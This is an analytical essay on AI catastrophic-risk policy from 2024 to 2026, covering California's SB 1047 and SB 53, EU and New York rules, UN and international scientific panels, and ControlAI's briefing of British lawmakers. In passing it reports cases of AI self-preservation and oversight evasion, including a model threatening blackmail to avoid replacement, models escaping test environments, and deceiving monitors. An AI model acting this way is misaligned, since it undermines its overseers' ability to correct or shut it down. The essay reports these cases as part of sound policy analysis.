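California's legislature had gone further than Congress. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to send safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

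Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether anyone used a model for something risky. But he called the threats "real" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the message faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

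When he announced the veto, Newsom said that experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li, a prominent AI researcher, had publicly opposed SB 1047 in early August.

The group published its final report in June 2025. It found that evidence linking AI to weapons of mass destruction and to loss of control had grown since its draft in March. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. It took no position on any bill.

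Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. When the state Senate passed it in May, by 37 votes to none, it mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers. In July, a few weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added duties for large developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". It also lists the changes that legislators made over the summer to satisfy the bill's opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

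| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Safety plan | Developer sends it to the attorney general | Large developer publishes it and must follow it |
| Switching models off | Developer must be able to do so | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
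| State body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports |
| Main penalty | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the rules |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

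This threshold is far below what people usually mean by a catastrophe. One airliner crash can kill several times as many people, and the Delphi panel of AI specialists used a threshold of a million deaths. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, so the definition became broader while most of the duties became weaker. A legislator could therefore support the law without believing that AI might end civilisation.

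SB 53 nevertheless covers loss of control in some detail. Large developers must assess the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary. They must also report any model that, outside a test, deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the state has no routine way of checking what developers tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much of SB 53 turns the voluntary promise made in Seoul into a legal duty and leaves each company to write its own framework.

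### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One of its recitals, the introductory passages that guide how courts read the law, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding diplomatic statement issued less than a year before the Act took effect.

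A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way for companies to comply with the law, though they may choose another. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Developers of the most advanced models who follow its safety chapter must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

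New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and replace much of the text with language close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and planned a new office to oversee developers.

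Federal politicians tried to stop laws of this kind. A budget bill included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December, Trump ordered his officials to challenge such laws in court. The Senate vote is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because many senators were defending children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of their states.

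The laws and the speeches differed partly because they came from different people; Vance, for example, had no vote on laws in California or the EU. Laws also take years to pass, so those of 2025 partly reflect what legislators came to believe in 2023 and 2024. Most of the new duties also required little new work from the companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks.

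### Whether the working group changed minds

California's legislators had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, before the working group existed, so they did not need it to convince them of the danger. Newsom accepted the danger in his message vetoing that bill. His stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models, yet SB 53 covers models of the same size and puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of them. If the experts had transformed Newsom's view of the risk, he might have been expected to want a stronger law than the one he vetoed.

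Legislators' response to the group's advice supports the same conclusion. The group's report called for outside checks on developers, but legislators removed the audits when industry objected and kept the recommendations that burdened companies least.

The group may have persuaded people whose opinions are not on record, such as the governor's staff. Li shows the clearest sign of a changed view. In 2024 she argued that SB 1047 would damage research, and in 2025 she put her name to a report that took loss of control seriously. But she had opposed that bill without denying the risk. New evidence may also have mattered more than the group did. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an experiment from May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would soon be replaced.

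The group probably gave Newsom political cover more than it changed his mind. He could tell technology companies that a prominent critic of the old bill had helped to write the principles behind the new one, and tell Wiener's supporters that he had kept his promise to act. In a rough comparison, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without such a commission, five days before California's experts published their final report, so legislators could evidently reach a similar view of the risk without an expert group. Hochul then signed a version modelled on the law Newsom had already signed.

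## Scientific panels and appeals to the United Nations, 2024 to mid-2026

Between 2024 and mid-2026, two international groups of scientists tried to give dozens of governments a shared account of what AI can do and how it might go wrong. One wrote the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The United States declined to back the latest edition of the safety report and voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

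### How scientists are supposed to persuade governments

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts change what governments think. In a 1992 article he described an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence about it and why it matters, and who want policy to reflect this. Ministers turn to such people when they face a technical question they cannot judge themselves. Some of the experts then take government posts, and their view can become the ministry's view and outlast the minister. Haas had earlier found that governments gave stronger support to a plan to clean up the Mediterranean once marine scientists and ecologists had become established in their administrations.

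Governments nominate scientists to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, and these scientists spend years reviewing published research. Delegates from the member governments then meet the scientists and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the research, but they can't stop delegates from leaving things out. In 2014 delegates cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, after some developing countries objected. But this process also makes the summary hard for governments to disown. A minister who quotes it knows that other governments approved the same words, so the findings become common knowledge among them.

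The IPCC's procedure is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts one cycle at six to seven years. An AI panel publishing now on that timetable would have started work before ChatGPT existed.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the secretariat is within Britain's AI Security Institute.

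Governments take part by nominating advisers. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each named one person to an advisory panel. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The independent experts who wrote the report, rather than the advisers, had full discretion over its content, and no government approves the text. This lets the experts publish quickly and avoid the kind of bargaining in which the IPCC lost its figures, but it also makes the report weak evidence of what governments believe. Nominating Zhu implied that Australia thought the project was worth a senior scientist's time, but did not commit it to any particular claim about loss of control.

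The 2025 edition divided expert opinion on loss of control into three groups. Some experts found it implausible within the next several years, others thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The edition did not give the number of experts in each group. The 2026 edition also sets out the disagreement without settling it. This is honest, but an official can quote whichever group suits the policy she already prefers. The IPCC, by contrast, attaches agreed terms to its findings, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

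China and the European Union are among those backing the 2026 edition of the safety report. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The safety report makes no policy recommendations and controls nothing, but it comes from the kind of international process that the administration distrusts. Two months before Kratsios spoke, the administration's AI Action Plan had called for research on controlling advanced systems, so the refusal does not show that American officials had stopped believing in the risks.

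### The UN panel

World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI within the UN. Member states adopted its rules without a vote in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, and report once a year without prescribing policy. The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so it cannot assess some of the dangers that security officials would find easiest to recognise, such as AI in nuclear command systems.

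Governments argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a loose role in guiding its administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The final resolution does not include this council. Governments appoint the members and can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but they do not vote on the report's text.

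| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments choose | They nominate authors | They nominate one adviser each | They appoint the members by vote |
| Who decides the wording | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The independent experts | The 40 members |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate", and Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. These objections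 concern jurisdiction and conflicts of interest, and the UN's account of the meeting doesn't show supporters discussing catastrophe either. Many supporters spoke about including developing countries, and China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries get the skills and equipment to use AI) as a core issue. The vote therefore shows wide support for having a panel, but it is weak evidence of how many governments fear AI.

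### What the 40 members agreed on

The panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The report covers many subjects besides catastrophe, including earlier detection of breast cancer, sexual deepfakes, and machine translation that has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is misuse by novices in areas from fraud to biotechnology. It then states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The summary gives no probability, sets no threshold for "catastrophic", and doesn't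 mention extinction.

News coverage mostly quoted a different sentence, which warns that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will be free of "catastrophic harm", whether the AI acts by itself or malicious people use it. The press release from the United Nations (2026) attributed this sentence to Bengio, but Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) attributed the warning to the panel, as did the UN's own news service a few days later. The difference matters because Bengio had been giving such warnings since 2023, and it would be much bigger news if 40 scientists from 37 countries had all agreed to the sentence.

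It is also unclear how firmly the 40 members agreed on the milder wording. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on", according to a UN transcript. But the report's disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" and says members are not expected to endorse every point, so a member could reject the sentence about catastrophe without anyone outside the panel knowing. In February Britain's delegate had urged the members to publish rules for handling differences of opinion. A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had still not explained how it secures its independence.

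The members included two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, so scientists from rival powers put their names to a text that treats loss of control as a real problem. The writing took about six weeks. Ressa said the hardest part "was not the differences between nations".

The UN panel relied partly on the safety report, however, citing it for several of its main points about AI systems that diverge from human goals and about the weakness of safety testing. Bengio also leads one and co-leads the other. An official who reads both may wrongly think that two groups reached the same conclusion separately.

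Haas would expect some overlap, since an epistemic community is a network of people who know one another. The scientists around Bengio fit his description fairly well. AI researchers as a whole do not, because they disagree about what would cause a catastrophe and whether anything would, as Field's survey shows. A government that doubts Bengio can find several eminent scientists who share its doubts. Governments that doubted the IPCC had few to turn to, because climate scientists had settled the basic physics of warming before the IPCC existed.

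### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same UN resolution had created, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Only 28 countries were at Bletchley. Bengio told the opening session that AI's intelligence would keep growing and could change the balance of power on the planet. "It sounds like science fiction, but it's a real possibility," he said, anticipating the objection that Brad Sherman had faced in Congress.

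Most governments had come to the meeting to discuss subjects other than catastrophic risk. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group in the UN's consultation to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for safety testing but gave special attention to children, proposing a pledge to protect them from AI. The two countries that chaired the meeting then wrote a summary. An abstract from the UN Innovation Network lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Neither catastrophic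 risk nor loss of control is on the list.

The governments could have produced this ranking even if they believed the panel. A minister from a country with one small data centre can help train engineers but can do almost nothing about the safety of a model in San Francisco, so she may accept Bengio's warning and still spend her two days in Geneva asking for computing power. But the ranking suggests that presenting a warning to 163 delegations is a weak way to get them to act on it, especially as the panel isn't allowed to make recommendations. Bengio defended that restriction at the launch, saying that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

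Specialists who discussed the meeting at a closed event in late July were more positive. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, several credited the panel with widening the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, though others found the Geneva talks abstract.

### Red lines and superintelligence

Campaigners tried to show governments more directly that influential people agree. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signers wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no developer or government may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA, the think tank whose head divided policymakers into levels of conviction, helped organise the call.

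Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* lists ten Nobel laureates among the signers, along with former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The call cited engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the difficulty of keeping control of AI, so signers could have had different dangers in mind.

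The call did not say where the red lines should be, which helped to attract signatures but left governments with nothing specific to accept or reject. Many of the same people had signed an earlier, more specific statement, which proposed banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately do badly on safety tests. Its supporters included senior Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

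Governments will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 deadline. In September 2026 The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no international agreement on red lines existed, and in late November Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework within another year. The European Union's binding prohibitions restrict uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but not the capabilities an AI system may have. Transformer had predicted the failure when the call came out, mainly because the American government opposed international rules.

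The Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025, a month after the red lines call, and was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed both the statement and the red lines call. The organisers also recruited people who agree on very little else, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed as well. A Republican senator who worried about superintelligence could now see that prominent people on her own side were willing to voice the same worry in public.

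Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not join the call for a ban. All three had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, so their absence is better evidence of their opposition to a ban than of their view of the danger.

The best-known politicians and officials on both lists had left office. Former presidents and generals can speak freely because they no longer risk embarrassing a ministry or losing an election, so their signatures are decent evidence of their own views. The signatures are much weaker evidence of what their successors think, since Rice and Mullen may have formed their opinions in retirement, when they had more time to read and were around different people. A serving official who shares their concern learns from the lists that it is respectable, but still doesn't know how many of her colleagues share it.

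### Traces in laws and speeches

The clearest signs that the scientific reports reached lawmakers come from the closed event in July 2026, where participants spoke on condition of anonymity. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants said the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on both the International AI Safety Report and the state's own expert group. They also said the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law.

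Both claims are second-hand, and neither shows that anyone changed their mind. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 five months before the first full edition of the safety report came out, so the report probably only helped the drafters of SB 53 decide what companies should disclose. The safety report puts loss of control under "malfunction", together with ordinary unreliability, so a Chinese official could adopt the category while thinking only of chatbots that give wrong answers. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AGI. Some thought that recent American policy and new AI models had already begun to change China's position. The summary does not record anyone crediting the scientific reports with such a change.

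Expert statements may also have affected diplomacy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, states that unofficial meetings of scientists, including one in Beijing in 2024, "have informed" later negotiations between governments. This does not show that the scientists' statements persuaded diplomats.

Haas's theory suggests another kind of influence, in which experts help write the rules. Bengio did this when he helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice while chairing the safety report. The European Commission had given him and the other experts the job of writing the code, so he could get loss of control into it without first persuading a minister.

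Among serving officials, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come closest to the language of the appeals. He told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and asked the countries that develop it to agree on red lines. His demand resembles the call of a year earlier. But he gave the examples of AI escaping its testing environment and blackmailing developers to avoid being turned off, and AI companies had by then reported similar behaviour in their own models. Those reports may have persuaded him more than any panel or signed appeal did.

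## Briefing lawmakers one at a time, 2024 to 2026

Most of the politicians who signed the international appeals of 2025 had already left office. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed serving politicians, usually in private and one at a time. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction from AI. The signatures are public and easy to check, but it is much harder to tell how many resulted from the briefings, because nearly all the other figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

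### From a cold email to a debate

ControlAI's staff began with no contacts in Parliament. They write to politicians they have never met, offer a private briefing, and then ask for a signature. They then encourage the signer to speak in public, and they help with debates, amendments and bills. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who led many of the meetings, found that writing to everyone worked better than looking for politicians with an interest in AI. She kept following up when people did not reply, and ended meetings by asking which colleagues she should see next.

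A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she opens by handing over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting the politician read the names of those who signed it, rather than asserting herself that AI could kill everyone, because a campaigner has little authority to say so. She then explains that engineers do not write an AI system's abilities line by line, so it can behave in ways nobody intended. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before anyone uses them. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

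ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. It first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

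A politician could agree with all of this without expecting AI to threaten humanity's survival, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The strongest claim a signer makes in her own name is about security. García Martínez treats a signature as an acknowledgement that AI poses an extinction risk. Most signers probably meant that, since they had just been briefed on the risk, but the wording would allow a cautious politician who hopes to become a minister to say later that she meant something weaker.

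### What the lawmakers knew and asked

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 politicians from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five assistants, many of whom are busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. The estimate is one campaigner's impression, and it covers only politicians who had agreed to a meeting about AI. Politicians in general may have known even less.

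Many lawmakers were glad to be able to ask basic questions. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from an organisation concerned with the risks. They were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

Their objections had little to do with the technical arguments that divide AI researchers. Some suspected company heads of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. One politician trusted the companies' directors to stop anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". An assistant thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". Others accepted the danger but were defeatist, pointing out that governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

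One politician interrupted a briefing to ask what she was supposed to do about the risk, since she could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez began to mention practical steps earlier in her meetings. Nathan and Hyams found a similar "problem-solving mindset" among officials before 2023.

Embarrassment was the fear that mattered most for the campaign. When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes came to believe them. They were wrong, though the prediction may have been accurate for the first few months, when anyone who signed would have been one of only a few.

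### How many signed

The fullest account of the campaign's results is an article on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user lgonza and a co-author. It reports that the campaign had gained 125 signatories by May 2026 through more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees worked directly on the British parliamentary campaign.

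| Where the signatories sit | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons and House of Lords | 93 | About 1,450 | 6% |
| Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | 32 | 279 | 11% |
| All of these | 125 | About 1,730 | 7% |

lgonza and the co-author put the total at 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies about 1,400 of them, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone, so they seem to have counted the 32 devolved signatories but left their legislatures out of the denominator.

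The 48.5% rate applies only to people who accepted a meeting, who were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. If all 160 meetings had been with politicians who did not yet support the campaign, that rate would account for about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people must have signed without a meeting or decided before it began. ControlAI's supporters also email their own representatives, but lgonza and the co-author credit these emails with only 5 to 10 signatures.

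ControlAI's own accounts date the start of the campaign to September, November or December 2024. García Martínez places her first meetings in September and the start of systematic briefing in November, while an impact report by the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), counts results from December. The campaign averaged 94 signatures a year if measured over 16 months, as lgonza and the co-author measure it, but 75 if measured over the 20 months from September 2024.

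The total has barely changed since. Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave "more than 125" on 30 July, as did ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, in August. The figure is rounded, so it could leave out some growth, and some signatories may have lost their seats in the Scottish and Welsh elections two days after the May count.

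### Whether support feeds on itself

ControlAI expected each signature to make the next one easier to get. García Martínez recalls that the first supporters were the hardest to find because they took the greatest risk. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, growth was steady and depended on holding more briefings. After that, she writes, it became "non-linear", as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs found it easier to join once they saw people they trusted on the list. The aim was to make the risk from AI common knowledge among politicians.

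In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen. In his threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The member with a threshold of 0 signs even though nobody else has. The member with a threshold of 1 then signs, followed by the member with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the second member's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first member would still sign, but nobody would follow, and the total would stay at one.

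The average threshold is 49.5 signatures in the first parliament and 49.51 in the second, but anyone who counted signatures would conclude that the first was united and the second indifferent. A single briefing could lead everyone in the second parliament to sign. Two of its members are waiting for two signatures, and if a campaigner persuades either of them, the other follows and then everyone else does. Of the 100 members, 98 would sign because of their colleagues and only one because of the briefing.

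If the model is right, later signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than early ones. A member who signs after 90 colleagues have signed may care very little about AI.

The dated totals below allow a rough test. The first is an estimate based on García Martínez's report that one in three of the lawmakers she had met by mid-May 2025 had signed. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* dates the hundredth supporter to the week of 11 December, and the January total comes from Miotti's report.

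| Date | UK signatories | Average monthly gain since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 | 3 or 4 since the campaign began |
| 11 December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 |
| End of January 2026 | Over 110 | About 6 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |

Signatures came in about three times as fast in the second half of 2025 as before, although García Martínez was not giving briefings more often. She held about 70 first meetings up to mid-May 2025 and about 70 more by February 2026, roughly eight a month in both periods. So each briefing was leading to more signatures, or people who had never had one were signing. Colleagues' signatures plausibly encouraged others to sign. But her pitch had also improved, introductions may have led her to more sympathetic people, and some politicians she had briefed early may have taken months to decide. She also credits the spread of sexual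 deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but by then the number of signatures was growing more slowly. A slowdown is consistent with the threshold model, because a campaign that has recruited everyone with a low threshold will stall until something persuades the rest. But it does mean that neither 50 nor 100 supporters were enough to set off a cascade through the whole Parliament.

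The 44 MPs on ControlAI's list include all four Plaid Cymru members and all four Greens elected in 2024, and five of the nine from the Scottish National Party. The list also has 25 of Labour's roughly 400 MPs, three of the 121 Conservatives elected and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats. Support seems to have spread most easily in small groups whose members all know one another. But small opposition parties also agree with one another more than large ones do, and their MPs have less to lose by criticising the government or the technology industry. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties in her meetings, where a politician's background in computing or environmental policy mattered more.

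### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also conclude that donors worried about extinction should give ControlAI more money.

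Five of the eight campaigns are not really comparable. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, a development charity, counts members of parliamentary groups that it has supported over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group each recruited within a single party. The other three are closer matches, and the rates below follow from lgonza and the co-author's own figures.

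| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, including 32 outside Westminster | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
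| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited supporters quickly by these standards, but whether it was the fastest depends on who is counted. It had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour also recruited 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge recruited 87. The figures also do not support the claim that ControlAI won more supporters per member of staff than Zero Hour, whose range of 22 to 45 includes ControlAI's 31. Zero Hour's rate is an average over five and a half years, while ControlAI's covers only its early months, when a campaign can recruit the people who are easiest to persuade.

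lgonza and the co-author make a fairer point about the difficulty of ControlAI's task. Climate campaigners worked on a subject that Parliament already knew well, and the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. In 2024 few politicians anywhere had said publicly that AI might cause extinction. But lgonza and the co-author go too far when they describe ControlAI's campaign as having no advantages. ControlAI could show politicians a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, a poll in which large majorities supported regulation, and the government's own promise to legislate.

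The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, but nothing ControlAI has proposed has become law.

### Backbenchers and ministers

British ministers control most of Parliament's time, and a bill they oppose rarely passes. Technology companies therefore concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers and peers. Using published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in that period. The department responsible for technology held 314 of the 530, roughly five a week, and its ministers heard from 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry combined had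 28.

The 530 is a minimum, because ministers do not have to disclose informal contacts and nobody publishes a list of backbenchers' meetings. ControlAI's allies made the count, and they point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. Many of the meetings may have been about data centres or hospital software, with no mention of catastrophic risk. Still, the figures show that 125 signatures are a poor guide to what ministers were hearing. A minister at the technology department could have gone all of 2025 without anyone raising extinction in a formal meeting.

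Peers raised the risk from superintelligence with ministers in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, and to seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who had signed the statement, led a debate on an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support, as did Baroness Foster (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February Baroness Berger, another signatory, asked when superintelligence might arrive. The government's spokesman replied that there was "considerable debate", and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He called the possibility significant for national security but offered no new policy in his opening answer.

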